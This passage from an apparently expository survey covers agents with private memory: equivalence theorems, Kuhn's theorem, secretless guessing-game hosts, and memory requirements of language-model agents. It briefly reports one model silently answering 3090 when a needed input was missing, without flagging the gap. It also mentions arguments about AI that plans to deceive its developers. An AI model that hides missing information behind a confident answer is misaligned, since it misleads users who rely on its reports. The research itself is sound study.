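A function of the history has no access to a note, but its first greeting is evidence of what the note would have contained, and the second greeting can depend on it. If the first greeting was formal, the second should be formal with probability $0.41/0.5 = 0.82$. If the first was informal, the second should be formal with probability $0.09/0.5 = 0.18$. The four pairs $aa$, $ab$, $ba$ and $bb$ then have probabilities 0.41, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.41, the same as for the agent with the note.

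The same rule works for later replies. After two formal greetings, the third is formal with probability 0.89, and this probability approaches 0.9 as the run of formal greetings gets longer. After one greeting of each kind, the probability returns to 0.5 because the evidence for the two styles is equal.

### Alexander's theorem

Alexander proves that such a function exists for any agent with private memory. Let $M$ be the set of memories the agent can write. At step $n$, the agent $\pi$ takes as input everything it has seen, done and written,

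$$o_1, a_1, m_1, \dots, o_{n-1}, a_{n-1}, m_{n-1}, o_n,$$

and gives a probability to each pair of an action $a_n$ and a memory $m_n$. It can therefore reread every note it has ever made. The environment $\mu$ gives probabilities for the next observation based only on past observations and actions.

The proof needs a measure of the agent's part in a history. Let $P^\pi(h)$ be the probability that $\pi$ takes the actions in $h$, given that it receives the observations in $h$. If $h$ ends with the action $a_n$, this is a sum over all the notes the agent might have written along the way:

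$$P^\pi(h) = \sum_{m_1, \dots, m_n} \; \prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi(a_t, m_t \mid o_1, a_1, m_1, \dots, o_t).$$

Similarly, let $P_\mu(h)$ be the probability that $\mu$ produces the observations in $h$, given the actions in $h$. When the two interact, the history $h$ occurs with probability

$$P^\pi_\mu(h) = P^\pi(h)\, P_\mu(h).$$

Because the notes are private, the probabilities given by the environment $\mu$ don't depend on them. Those probabilities are the same in every term of the sum, so they factor out. They would not factor out if the environment could read the notes.

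Write $h^\frown a$ for $h$ followed by $a$. The equivalent agent without private memory is

$$\pi'(a \mid h) = \frac{P^\pi(h^\frown a)}{P^\pi(h)}.$$

If $P^\pi(h) = 0$, the original agent $\pi$ could never have acted as $h$ describes, and $\pi'$ takes some fixed action $a_0$. Otherwise, $\pi$ has to take some action after $h$, so the numerators sum to the denominator and the probabilities sum to 1.

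We still need to show that every history has the same probability under $\pi'$ and $\pi$ in every environment. The proof is by induction on the length of the history. The empty history has probability 1 for both agents. Suppose the claim holds for a history $h$.

If an observation $o$ comes next, both probabilities gain the same factor, $\mu(o \mid h)$, so they stay equal.

If an action $a$ comes next and $P^\pi(h) = 0$, both probabilities are 0. Otherwise,

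$$P^{\pi'}_\mu(h^\frown a) = P^\pi_\mu(h)\,\pi'(a \mid h) = P^\pi(h)\,P_\mu(h)\,\frac{P^\pi(h^\frown a)}{P^\pi(h)} = P_\mu(h)\,P^\pi(h^\frown a).$$

The right-hand side is $P^\pi_\mu(h^\frown a)$, because $P_\mu$ takes the agent's actions as given, so appending $a$ to the history doesn't change $P_\mu$. This completes the proof.

In reinforcement learning, each observation comes with a reward. Two agents that give every history the same probability have the same expected total reward in every environment where that expectation exists, so private memory gives an agent no advantage in expected total reward.

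The equivalent agent may have to choose actions at random where the original did not. Suppose the mail agent tosses its coin once, notes a greeting style and always uses that style. Its only random step is writing the note. The equivalent function has to choose the first greeting at random and then repeat it. Alexander's agents choose an action and a memory together, whereas Wooldridge's update their state first and then act. The paper says that the theorem extends to agents that write to memory before acting, after acting or both, but leaves the details to the reader. The proof still works for these agents because it uses only $P^\pi$, which doesn't depend on when the agent writes.

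If the history leaves out a randomising agent's own actions, a function of that history may be unable to reproduce the agent's behaviour. In the greeting example, suppose the log held only the messages received, and that these were the same whatever greeting the agent used. A function of that log would have to give the second greeting the same probability of being formal whether or not the first was. To make each greeting formal half the time, as the original agent does, it would have to use 0.5 both times, so $P(aa)$ would be 0.25 instead of 0.41.

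### Kuhn's theorem

In 1953, Harold Kuhn published a closely related result in game theory, comparing two ways for a player to randomise. An information set is a group of positions that a player can't tell apart, as in poker. A pure strategy picks one action for every information set. A player with a mixed strategy draws a pure strategy at random before the game and follows it throughout. A player with a behavioural strategy makes a separate random choice at each information set. The pure strategy drawn in advance corresponds to private memory, and the behavioural strategy corresponds to a history-based policy.

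Kuhn's theorem concerns games with perfect recall, in which players remember what they knew and chose at each earlier move. In such a game, every mixed strategy has a behavioural strategy that leads to each outcome with the same probability, whatever the other players do. The proof in Sakos's *Lecture 13* (2025) uses the same kind of ratio as Alexander's. Let $r(\alpha)$ be the probability that the player draws a plan containing the action $\alpha$ and all the player's earlier actions leading to it. If $\beta$ is the player's previous action, the behavioural strategy takes $\alpha$ with probability $r(\alpha)/r(\beta)$.

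Kuhn also proved the converse, which most textbooks omit, as Foo and Schipper (2025) point out in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*. If every mixed strategy in a game has a behavioural equivalent, the game has perfect recall. Players who forget their own moves therefore always have some mixed strategy that they cannot imitate with a behavioural one. This applies to the mail agent that keeps no record of its greetings.

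Forgetful players can also achieve outcomes with a behavioural strategy that they cannot achieve with any mixed strategy. The absent-minded driver can get an average payoff of $4/3$ by choosing at random at each exit, but no more than 1 by drawing a pure strategy at random before the trip.

In games with perfect recall, a strategy can be much shorter to write down without the private plan. With 20 information sets and two actions at each, there are $2^{20}$ pure strategies, so a mixed strategy may need over a million probabilities, while a behavioural strategy needs 20. Finding those 20 from the mixed strategy can still take a lot of computation, since each is a ratio of sums over pure strategies.

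### Mixtures of agents

A program can combine several agents by choosing one at random when it starts, storing the choice and acting as that agent for the whole run. Suppose it picks agent $\pi_i$ with probability $w_i$. Its expected reward in any environment is then the average of the agents' expected rewards, weighted by the $w_i$. A function of the history has nowhere to store the choice. In 2023, before the general theorem, Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*, showed how to define a function that earns the same average:

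$$\pi_w(a \mid h) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, P^{\pi_i}(h^\frown a)}{\sum_i w_i\, P^{\pi_i}(h)}.$$

They suggest reading the formula as Bayesian inference about which agent is in control. The weights $w_i$ are the initial probabilities, and each action updates them. In the greeting example, one formal greeting raises the probability of style 1 from 0.5 to 0.9, so the next greeting is formal with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$.

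A shorter proof uses Alexander's general theorem. The average reward of the program that stores its choice is obvious, and the theorem gives an equivalent function of the agent's history.

Choosing an agent once is different from choosing again at every step. Suppose a customer pays 1 for two replies if their greetings match, and nothing otherwise. An agent that is always formal earns 1, as does one that is always informal, and so does a mixture that picks one of them at random at the start. An agent that tosses a coin before each reply to decide which of the two to imitate earns $1/2$ on average. Alexander and colleagues value the mixture because the agents' weaknesses can't compound one another, at least as measured by expected reward. Neither can their strengths, so a mixture never does better than its best member.

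### What the equivalent agent costs

The sum that defines $P^\pi(h)$ has one term for every sequence of notes the agent might have written. With two possible notes per step, there are about a billion sequences after 30 steps. If the set of possible notes is infinite, the sum can become an infinite series. Alexander therefore grants that private memory can save running time. Alexander adds in a footnote that if running $\pi$ produced conscious experience, running it on so many inputs to compute $\pi'$ might raise ethical questions.

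The amount of computation doesn't always grow exponentially. A state machine reads only its present state, so a program can combine all the sequences that end in the same state into one running total. With $k$ states, it carries $k$ totals through the history and does about $k^2$ multiplications per step. The greeting agent needs two totals. But a function that keeps nothing between calls has to start from the beginning of the history each time. If the agent's choices depend on all of its old notes, two sequences that end in the same note may still lead to different behaviour, so the program can't merge them.

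Private memory can also make an agent easier to build. A programmer can write "toss a coin and remember the result" in one line. To write the equivalent function of the agent's history, the programmer has to work out how likely each possible past was to produce the recorded greetings.

The theorem's proof also does not cover environments that can simulate the agent, and it assumes that the agent has no source of information outside its history. Alexander and colleagues give the example of a program that checks the computer's clock when it starts and acts as one agent in the morning and another in the afternoon. No function of the history corresponds to this program unless the modeller counts the clock reading as an observation.

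### Playing a guessing game without a secret

In the game Bulls-and-Cows, the host thinks of a five-digit number with no repeated digits and the player tries to guess it. After each guess, the host says how many digits are in the right place and how many are correct but in the wrong place. There are 27,216 possible secrets, and the host seems to need to remember one of them.

*Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) describes a number-guessing game whose host stores no secret number. For each guess, this "superposition host" picks a random number that fits all its previous answers, scores the guess against it and then discards it. Each possible game has exactly the same probability as it would with an honest host that draws a secret number at random. In simulations of 300 games per host, the player needed an average of 5.92 guesses with either host.

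The superposition host is Alexander's $\pi'$ for this game. Let $C_t$ be the set of numbers that fit the first $t$ answers. An honest host gives those answers with probability $|C_t|/27{,}216$, so the ratio in the construction is $|C_t|/|C_{t-1}|$. For example, if 3,864 numbers are still possible and 186 of them would produce a given answer, the host gives that answer with probability about 0.05.

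This appears to conflict with an impossibility theorem. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) proves that an agent that sees only the public conversation can't guarantee both that the transcript leaves more than one secret possible and that its answers are consistent with a fixed secret. Suppose two secrets fit the transcript, and the next question has a different correct answer for each. The agent's reply has the same probabilities whichever secret is true, so it can't be right in both cases.

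The argument works if there is a true secret outside the transcript, but the superposition host has none. Its answers always fit at least one number, but the number it will reveal isn't fixed until the answers have ruled out all the others. Baldelli and colleagues show that an agent can't be committed to a secret it hasn't stored. This is compatible with Alexander's result that a player can't detect the lack of commitment from a single game.

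A tester who can copy an agent can distinguish one with private memory from one without it. Baldelli and colleagues stopped games of Hangman after four turns and continued each one in several copies. In one copy, they asked the agent to reveal its word. In the others, they asked whether it was a particular candidate, using five candidates that fitted the game so far. To pass, an agent had to confirm the word it had revealed and reject the rest. Language models without private memory passed in 2% to 12% of games, depending on the model. The same models passed in 76% to 100% when a fixed procedure made them rewrite a private note at every turn.

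A perfect equivalent agent would usually fail this test too. Suppose only five words are possible, all equally likely, and the agent picks afresh in each copy. It then passes with probability $0.2 \times 0.8^4$, or about 8%. The theorem doesn't cover this test because it compares the probabilities of single histories, and an environment in Alexander's model can't copy an agent halfway through a run. Low scores therefore show that the models had no stored word, but not that they played Hangman worse than an agent with one.

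*On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* describes a test that an equivalent function of the history would pass. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) told language models to think of a number from 1 to 10, then asked in separate conversations whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on. The ten probabilities of "yes" add up to 1 for an honest agent with a stored number, and also for the equivalent function, since each conversation is a separate run. Of 17 models from 2024 and 2025, eleven had totals of 0.05 or less, which means they almost always answered no. One version of GPT-4o came close to 1 when choosing from ten numbers, but its total was 2.18 with three numbers and 0.08 with twenty.

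So an equivalent function exists, but a trained model may not compute it. Kocakir and Ugurdag found the same in November 2026, when they played five games of Bulls-and-Cows against ChatGPT's voice mode. The assistant said each time that it had chosen a number, and in every game it contradicted itself between the fourth and seventh turns. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possible number, but when the player guessed 73685, it replied that two digits were correct. Without a secret number to compare each guess with, a host has to make every answer consistent with all the earlier ones.

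Consistent answers don't guarantee a fair game either. Kocakir and Ugurdag also simulated a host that always gives whichever answer leaves the most possible numbers. Its answers never contradict each other, but the player needed 8.37 guesses on average. To rule this out, they propose that a server draw the number and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it before the first guess, so that the player can check at the end that the number never changed.

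### Lookup tables and the agent structure problem

Two agents can behave identically but arrive at their actions in different ways. In the extreme case, an agent is a lookup table that lists every possible history with the action to take after it. Suppose each message to the mail agent is either a request for the invoice or something else. A table covering the first 30 messages needs about 2.1 billion rows, while the equivalent state machine needs four. Both send the invoice exactly once, but the table does so without keeping track of anything, because whoever filled it in had already worked out every answer.

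The agent structure problem is to determine when one can infer an agent's internal organisation from its behaviour. Altair sets it out in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*. The working hypothesis is that an agent in the full sense has a model of the world, a planning module that predicts the results of possible actions, and a representation of its values that it uses to choose between those actions. The question is whether anything that reliably achieves good results in many environments must have roughly these parts.

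Good results alone don't show that something has the structure of an agent, since a lookup table can copy any successful agent. Altair suggests two ways to exclude such tables. One is to limit the length of the agent's description. A table grows exponentially with the length of the run, so a short program that performs as well must have compressed it, and the agent's structure might lie in that compression. The limit can't be too tight, because a ten-line program won't perform well at anything hard. The other way is to test the agent in a wider range of environments, where a finite table may lack the rows it needs. A table with a row for every possible history would pass any such test, so only the limit on length could exclude it.

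Altair's team hopes for a theorem that gives the minimum agent structure an agent must have, based on its size, running time and performance. Altair says that the team had not reached even a conjecture, because most of the terms were still undefined, and that a disproof would be just as exciting as a proof.

Researchers differ on how much this gap between behaviour and mechanism matters. Alexander concludes that leaving private memory out of the formal model is "not a big loss", and that the theorem partially justifies treating agents as mathematical functions. This is right for many purposes. Wooldridge gives the example of a program controlling a nuclear reactor. If the reactor doesn't blow up in any of the program's possible histories, it doesn't blow up under any behaviourally equivalent program, so an engineer can prove safety using whichever description is easier. This assumes that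 the equivalent program computes each action in time.

Altair cares about structure because many arguments about dangerous AI start from what is inside a model. For example, someone describes a system that plans to deceive its developers, then argues informally about how likely training is to produce one. Equivalence can't settle such arguments, because a system that plans and a table that copies its behavior have the same histories. Wooldridge makes the more practical objection that the abstract function gives "no clues" about how to design an agent.

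The mechanism also determines what a programmer can change. Suppose the firm wants all its replies to follow style 1 from tomorrow. If the mail agent has a private note, the programmer can overwrite it with "style 1". The equivalent function has no note, so the programmer has to rewrite the function or give it a false record of past greetings.

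## How much must an agent remember, and what does forgetting cost?

A function of the history can behave like any agent with private memory, but the history grows for as long as the agent runs, and a real computer has fixed storage. The agent must eventually act on a summary of its past. The necessary size of the summary depends on what the agent still has to do, and for some tasks one can calculate the exact number of bits.

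### Bounded agents

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023), in *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents*, define a bounded agent by four components:

- a finite set $S$ of internal states
- a starting state $s_0$
- a state-update function $u : S \times A \times O \to S$
- a policy $\pi : S \to \Delta(A)$

After each observation, the agent moves to the state $s_t = u(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$ and draws its next action from $\pi(s_t)$. This is Wooldridge's agent with state, except that the set of states must be finite, the agent may act at random, and the update also depends on the agent's last action.

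The size of a bounded agent is the number of states in $S$. In this form, the mail agent has three states (waiting, due and done), so its size is 3. Size grows quickly with storage, because $n$ bits allow $2^n$ states. One kilobyte of notes, or about 8,000 bits, allows $2^{8000}$ states.

In this model, $\pi$ stays fixed even as an agent learns, and learning changes the agent's state instead. Abel and colleagues count everything about the agent as part of its state, including its parameters and the weights of any neural network. For a Q-learning program, the state consists of the latest observation and the current table of estimates. The function $u$ contains the learning rule that revises the table, and $\pi$ looks up the action with the highest estimate in the current table. The same description applies to DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games, and MuZero, which also learned chess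 and Go.

Finite storage restricts learning. The standard proof that Q-learning converges requires the step size, which scales each correction to the table, to keep shrinking forever, but a program with finitely many states can store only finitely many step sizes. Abel and colleagues leave open whether a bounded version of Q-learning can be guaranteed to converge.

Their model also requires a deterministic update, which makes it less expressive than one that allows random updates. The mail agent that privately notes a greeting style needs only three states if it can choose its note at random: no note yet, style 1 and style 2. With a deterministic update, it has to track how many more formal than informal greetings it has sent, because each difference gives a different probability that the next greeting is formal. This difference can grow without limit, so no bounded agent with a deterministic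 update behaves exactly like the three-state agent.

Abel and colleagues define an agent's minimal size at a given time as the smallest number of states that could produce all of its future behaviour in its environment. This number never rises, and the agent's behaviour has converged once it stops falling. Suppose the customer always asks for the invoice within the first ten messages. The mail agent starts with a minimal size of 3, but from the eleventh message on it will never act again, so one state is enough. An agent that settles on a memoryless policy needs at most one state per possible observation.

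### Policies for a given memory

Sinha and Mahajan study agents of the same form but ask how well they can perform. Their agent state $Z_t$ is roughly the agent's summary of its current situation, without the weights and learning rules. It can be a window of recent observations, the activations of a recurrent network or a belief state. They pose three questions:

1. When does an agent lose nothing by choosing its actions from the agent state alone?
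2. If the update rule is fixed, which policy is best?
3. If only the set of agent states is fixed, which update rule and policy are best together?

As with belief states, an agent loses nothing if its state is enough to predict the next reward and its own next value. Formally, for every history $h_t$ that leads to the agent state $z_t$, and every action $a_t$,

$$\mathbb{E}[R_t \mid h_t, a_t] = r(z_t, a_t), \qquad P(z_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t) = P(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t).$$

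These two conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Suppose customers who have asked for an invoice more often are more likely to ask again. A mail agent that stores only whether it has sent the invoice can't predict the next message as well as an agent that counts requests, so it fails the second condition. It still acts optimally, because the right response to a repeated request is the same however likely the request was.

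Finding the best policy for a fixed update rule is difficult when the conditions fail. The agent may forget what it knew earlier, so Sinha and Mahajan treat the agent at different times as a team whose members have different information. In their solution, the designer tracks the joint probabilities of environment states and agent states, which change predictably under any given rule, and plans a sequence of rules before the run begins. This requires a full model of the environment. Programs that lack one often apply Q-learning to the agent state as if it were the state of an MDP. Under technical assumptions the estimates converge, but unlike in an MDP, the values they converge to depend on how the agent behaved while it was learning.

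Choosing the update rule as well makes the search larger. *My Brain is Full* (2013) shows that a policy with $k$ memory states is a memoryless policy for an enlarged POMDP whose state includes the contents of the memory, so the hardness results for memoryless policies carry over. To avoid the infinite space of beliefs, Meuleau and colleagues searched for the best finite automaton of a given size, but this problem is also NP-hard. With two observations, two actions and $k$ memory states, there are $(2k)^{2k}$ deterministic rules, which is 4 for one memory state, 256 for two and about 17 million for four. The problem remains NP-hard if the agent can randomise, but *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* shows that a computer can solve it using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

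### The price of a memory that is too small

Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2024), in *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs*, give an example in which one can calculate the loss. An agent moves along a row of numbered cells. In each cell, one of two actions earns 1 and moves the agent a cell to the right, while the other costs 1 and sends it back to the start. The right action follows a fixed pattern that never repeats, but the agent sees only which of two colours the cell has. An agent that remembers its past actions always knows where it is, and with $\gamma = 0.9$ it earns a discounted total of 10. The best fixed rule based on colour alone takes two correct steps and then a wrong one, over and over, for a total of

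$$\frac{1 + \gamma - \gamma^2}{1 - \gamma^3} = 4.022.$$

A small clock recovers much of the loss. Suppose the agent also has a counter that runs from 1 to $L$ and starts again, and it can use a different rule at each count. Sinha and colleagues searched all such policies:

| Length of the cycle, $L$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best total | 4.02 | 4.02 | 7.48 | 6.18 | 8.81 | 7.48 | 9.34 | 8.49 | 9.61 | 8.81 |

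A counter with four values does worse than one with three, even though it takes more storage. An agent with a four-step cycle can't imitate one with a three-step cycle because its counter returns to 1 at the wrong times. A six-step cycle can imitate a three-step one, so it never does worse. The four-value counter does worse only because the designer has fixed how it advances. An agent that could choose its own update rule could make a four-state counter repeat every three steps.

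For a memory that nearly meets the two conditions, Sinha and Mahajan give an upper limit on the loss. Suppose the agent's predicted rewards are wrong by at most $\varepsilon$, and its predicted probabilities for its next state are wrong by at most $\delta$, adding up the errors over all states. If it plans with these predictions, it loses at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left[\varepsilon + \gamma\,\delta\,\frac{V_{\max} - V_{\min}}{2}\right],$$

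where $V_{\max}$ and $V_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest values it calculates for any of its states. With rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.9$ and both errors at 0.01, the agent loses at most 1.1 out of a possible 10. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the same errors give a limit of 101, which is more than the 100 the agent could possibly earn. The formula is therefore little help for an agent that has to plan hundreds of steps ahead.

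### The smallest sufficient state

A job requires a minimum amount of memory, whichever agent does it. If the job specifies the correct response to every possible sequence of inputs, two past sequences can share an internal state only if they require the same responses to all possible later inputs. John Myhill and Anil Nerode used this test in the 1950s to find the smallest machine that can recognise a given pattern in a string of symbols.

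If an agent is in the same state after two histories, it will respond to the same future in the same way. When some future requires a different response after each history, the agent can't be sure of responding correctly in both cases. It therefore needs at least one separate state for each group of histories that require the same responses to every future.

One state per group is also enough. Two histories in the same group stay together after each is extended by the same message. An update function therefore needs only the current group and the new message to determine the next group.

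By this test, the mail agent cannot store less than the one bit per order it already stores. The correct response to the next request is an invoice after some histories and no action after others, and nothing else about the past matters. For 100 orders, the agent needs 100 bits, which fit in 13 bytes.

A small change to the job can change how much the agent must remember. Suppose the firm wants the agent to answer each repeated request with the date it sent the invoice, which could be any day of the year. There are now 366 groups, one for "not sent" and one for each date, so the agent needs about 8.5 bits per order. If the firm closes each order after 30 days and ignores later requests, the agent can delete its record of the order at that point.

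### The Execution Information Requirement

Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Dude, Where's My State?*, apply this test to language-model agents in the middle of a job. They divide a job after some step $t$ into the completed history and the remaining work. If the possible histories fall into $N_t$ groups, the Execution Information Requirement, or EIR, is

$$\text{EIR}_t = \log_2 N_t \text{ bits}.$$

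In their example, an agent has been exploring a program with a time zone bug. It still has to name the file to edit and decide whether the repaired code should return a time with its time zone ("aware") or without one ("naive"). Of the six possible histories of exploration, two lead to the same answer, the file `dates.py` and an aware time, even though the agent looked at different things. A third leads to `dates.py` and a naive time. The six histories lead to four different answers in total, so the agent has to remember $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits from its exploration and can forget the rest.

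The task description doesn't count toward the memory requirement if the agent can still read it. Any other record of the past that the agent can access counts as retained state, including files outside the agent. A mail agent that checks the "sent" folder therefore needs the same one bit as an agent that keeps its own list, but gets it from the folder.

Mehrotra and colleagues define information pressure as the ratio of the EIR to the available storage. When this ratio is above 1, no agent can be sure of success in every case. At 1 or below, success is possible, but the agent still has to keep the right information and use it correctly.

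The requirement isn't always obvious from the task. In one of their tests, Stepwise Sum, the agent receives a new number at each step and adds two of its last 16 answers to it, keeping only the last four digits. It learns which two answers to use only when the step arrives. Nobody ever asks for a stored answer by itself, so one might hope to store less than all 16. But the sums of pairs reveal nearly everything. For any three answers $a$, $b$ and $c$,

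$$(a+b) + (a+c) - (b+c) = 2a,$$

which determines $a$ except for a possible shift of 5,000, since $2 \times 5{,}000$ leaves the last four digits unchanged. Shifting all 16 answers by 5,000 would not change the sum of any pair. It would be exposed one step later, though, when the agent might have to add its newest answer, which has no shift, to an old one. The agent therefore needs all 16 answers, or about 212.6 bits, until only one step remains. At that point it can drop a single bit.

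If the agent only had to report the largest number at the end of the job, it would need about 13.3 bits of memory, enough for one four-digit number, no matter how many numbers it had seen.

### Separating lost information from hard computation

An agent that fails a long task may have lost information it needed, or it may have had all of it and made a mistake. Mehrotra and colleagues built a test framework called LACUNA to tell these apart. Its tasks are chains of 64 small steps, each of which combines a new input with earlier results. At every step, LACUNA clears the model's context and supplies only the rules, the current step and the latest $h$ results. The experimenters can change $h$ without changing the arithmetic.

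Mehrotra and colleagues first gave each model all the results it needed, so any errors had to come from computation or from following the instructions badly. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 got every step of Stepwise Sum right. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 0.040 without a calculator and 1.000 with one, so they left it out of the memory tests that depended on arithmetic.

The researchers then restored missing information to see whether the errors disappeared. In a task called Store–Recall, the model alternates between receiving a number to store and repeating an earlier one. The harness kept only the last four results, so some of the numbers the model had to repeat were missing. On those steps, accuracy averaged 11.3% with nothing added. Supplying the missing number raised accuracy to 100% for all four models. Supplying an irrelevant number of the same length gave 0%, so the extra text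 alone did not help.

Mehrotra and colleagues attribute the 11.3% to lucky guesses. A blind guess at a four-digit number would be right only once in 10,000 tries, so the models probably weren't guessing blindly. The last four results, which are visible to the model, can include answers to earlier recall steps, and one of those answers can repeat the missing number under a different label. A model that picked one of the four visible numbers would therefore sometimes be right.

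The damage from a missing result also depends on what later steps do with it. These are the average scores of the three stronger models when the steps could call on any of the last 16 results:

| Results kept | Store–Recall | Stepwise Maximum | Stepwise Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 12 | 0.875 | 0.836 | 0.292 |
| 8 | 0.773 | 0.770 | 0.161 |
| 4 | 0.667 | 0.570 | 0.089 |

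In Store–Recall, a wrong answer usually affects only one step. At half the steps, the model only has to submit the number it has received, so a score of 0.667 means it got about a third of the recalls right. In Stepwise Maximum, where each step takes the largest of its inputs, a missing number matters only if it was the largest. In Stepwise Sum, every wrong answer can become an input to later steps. During one run with 12 results kept, the model made no arithmetic errors, but it gave 19 wrong answers at steps where an input was missing and another 26 because it added numbers that were already wrong.

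At step 7 of one task in the logs, the models needed two earlier results, but one was missing. They had no way to fetch it, so they could have reached the correct answer, 6392, only by luck. GPT-5.6 answered 3090 without comment, while Claude Opus 4.6 noted that the result wasn't available and carried on. GPT-5.6's behaviour is more worrying, because a user who saw only its answer would not know that anything was missing.

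### Enough room but the wrong contents

An agent can have enough storage and still discard what it needs. In one version of Stepwise Sum, the agent could store all 16 results that the next step might use. It scored 0.934 when it kept the latest 16, but only 0.410 when it used a common rule that discards whatever has gone unused for longest. That rule can keep a result because a recent step used it, even if it is now too old for any later step, and discard a newer one that hasn't been used yet. Restoring the discarded results brought the score back to 0.934, while supplying irrelevant numbers instead raised it only to 0.444. Doubling the storage raised the score from 0.410 to 0.925.

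An agent can manage with less memory if its rule for what to discard is based on the structure of the task. In a simulation of Store–Recall, only eight stored numbers could be needed at any time. Keeping the eight latest results wasted half the memory on answers to earlier recalls, and the needed number was missing 49% of the time. When the rule was to discard recall answers first, the needed number was never missing.

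### Recomputing what is lost

An agent that has lost a result can sometimes work it out again. The earlier results that it needs for this may also be missing, and so may the results behind those. Mehrotra and colleagues call the full set of steps that the agent has to repeat a recovery cone. They measured the average cost of recovering one result late in a 64-step task:

| Inputs to each step | Steps repeated, storing results along the way | Steps repeated, storing nothing |
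|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0 | 13 |
| 2 | 38.5 | 44,000 |
| 4 | 45.3 | 11 billion |

The last column grows so fast because different branches of the calculation repeat the same early steps. Suppose each step needs the results of the two before it, and the agent has the first two results. Working out the thirtieth takes fewer than 30 calculations if the agent stores each new result, but about 830,000 if it starts again whenever it needs one. Reading the thirtieth result from a file would take one step. Recomputing is therefore a poor substitute for storage unless the agent has some memory for intermediate results.

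In 88 trials, Mehrotra and colleagues let models choose which earlier steps to look up while the harness did the arithmetic. The models recovered the result in 69 trials, always with the fewest possible lookups. In the other 19, they stopped too early.

### Memory in 72,562 software-agent runs

Real programming jobs don't come with a list of which steps depend on which, so Mehrotra and colleagues built VESTIGE to estimate memory demand from the log of a finished run. VESTIGE replays the log, links each action to the files it read or changed, and uses the known fix for the bug to identify the relevant files. At each point in the run, it adds up the length of the relevant file contents that the agent used again later. The highest total is the run's peak memory demand.

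They applied this to 72,562 runs by agents repairing software. High demand hardly predicted failure. When a failed run and a successful run are picked at random, the failed one should have the higher peak demand 50% of the time if there is no connection. It did so 54% of the time in one collection, 44% in another and 53% in the third.

A closer analysis covered 3,592 runs of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, in which the harness had shortened a long file and cut out a line that the known fix changes. After adjustment for run length, each doubling of peak memory demand was associated with 2.2% higher odds of failure. Tasks that need more memory also tend to be harder in other ways, and after further adjustment for task difficulty the increase was 1.6%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8% lower to 4.1% higher, so the data no longer showed a clear effect.

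Agents that saw the missing line later, before they edited the file, succeeded in 48.5% of runs, compared with 35.8% for agents that never saw it. This gap also disappeared after adjustment for the mix of tasks. Without the adjustment, the gap would have looked like good evidence that the missing line caused the failures.

These null results are compatible with the large effects in the artificial tasks. Demand should cause trouble only when it exceeds what the agent can reach. Peak demand averaged about 4,500 tokens across all the OpenHands runs, while models of this kind can typically take in 128,000. A coding agent can also reopen a file or find a different fix, whereas the models in the restoration test had no way to get the missing number. The estimates are also rough, because only 57.4% of the OpenHands runs opened any file that the known fix changes, and VESTIGE records zero demand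 for the rest.

One difference between failed and successful runs remained. In 4,987 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source projects, agents became less likely to reread a file as more text piled up since they last saw it. For the files that mattered, this decline was steeper in failed runs, compared with other files and with successful runs. The extra decline was 4.9% for each doubling of the amount of text, or about a quarter over the six doublings from 500 to 32,000 tokens. Another way of measuring the gaps between readings also showed a steeper decline, but the result was not statistically significant. We also can't tell from the logs whether an agent had forgotten the file, remembered it well enough not to reread it, or was pursuing a different idea.

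### Allowing for some errors

The EIR is the memory an agent needs to be right in every possible case, so rare cases count as much as common ones. If a customer might ask for any of the last 1,000 letters, the mail agent has to keep them all, even if nearly everyone asks for the latest. The EIR therefore doesn't predict average performance. With room for 12 results out of 16, the models scored 0.875 on Store–Recall and 0.292 on Stepwise Sum. In a simulation of Stepwise Sum with the same room, a rule that was given advance information about which results would be needed always had them in memory.

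The EIR also leaves out the work of computing the summary. If an agent only has left to say whether a huge number is prime, one bit of memory is enough, but it has to test the number before it can discard the number. Calculating the requirement exactly takes a full list of possible histories, future inputs and correct responses, which is rarely available for real jobs.

*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that must shorten a long conversation before they know the next question, and it allows for errors. The agent's task is like one in which Alice has the conversation and sends a single note to Bob, who has the question and must answer it from the note. For any permitted error rate, the shortest summary that works is exactly as long as the shortest note that works, because the same writing and reading procedures solve both problems. Researchers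 have studied the length of such notes for decades under the name one-way communication complexity, so their results apply directly to summaries. The error rate can be required to hold for every conversation and question, or only on average over a known distribution. The average requirement never takes a longer note and often allows a shorter one.

Allowing even a small error rate can save a lot of space. Suppose the mail agent has invoiced 15,000 orders with twelve-digit numbers and has to recognise repeated requests. An exact record takes about 27 bits per order. A Bloom filter, a compact table that never misses an entry but sometimes reports one that isn't there, takes about 10 bits per order if the firm accepts a 1% error rate. The agent would never invoice an order twice, but it would mistake about 1% of new orders for ones it had already invoiced, and those customers would not get an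 invoice.

Tirmazi and colleagues used this comparison to test a commercial summarising service from Anthropic. They gave it a list of 15,000 items, told it they would ask only whether a given item was on the list, and then did so. Its answers were wrong almost as often as random guesses, while a Bloom filter of the same size did much better. A control experiment traced the errors to information lost in the summary. A long list of arbitrary items is especially hard to summarise in prose, so the service may do much better on an ordinary conversation.

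An agent could avoid relying on an old summary by storing the full history and writing a new summary for each question. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that with Claude Fable 5, a history of 800,000 tokens and a summary of 100,000, each question would cost \$13 and take about 26 minutes. Most agents therefore continue from the summary they already have, and when that grows too long, they summarise it again. The second summary can't restore anything the first one left out.

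## Where do real software agents keep their state?

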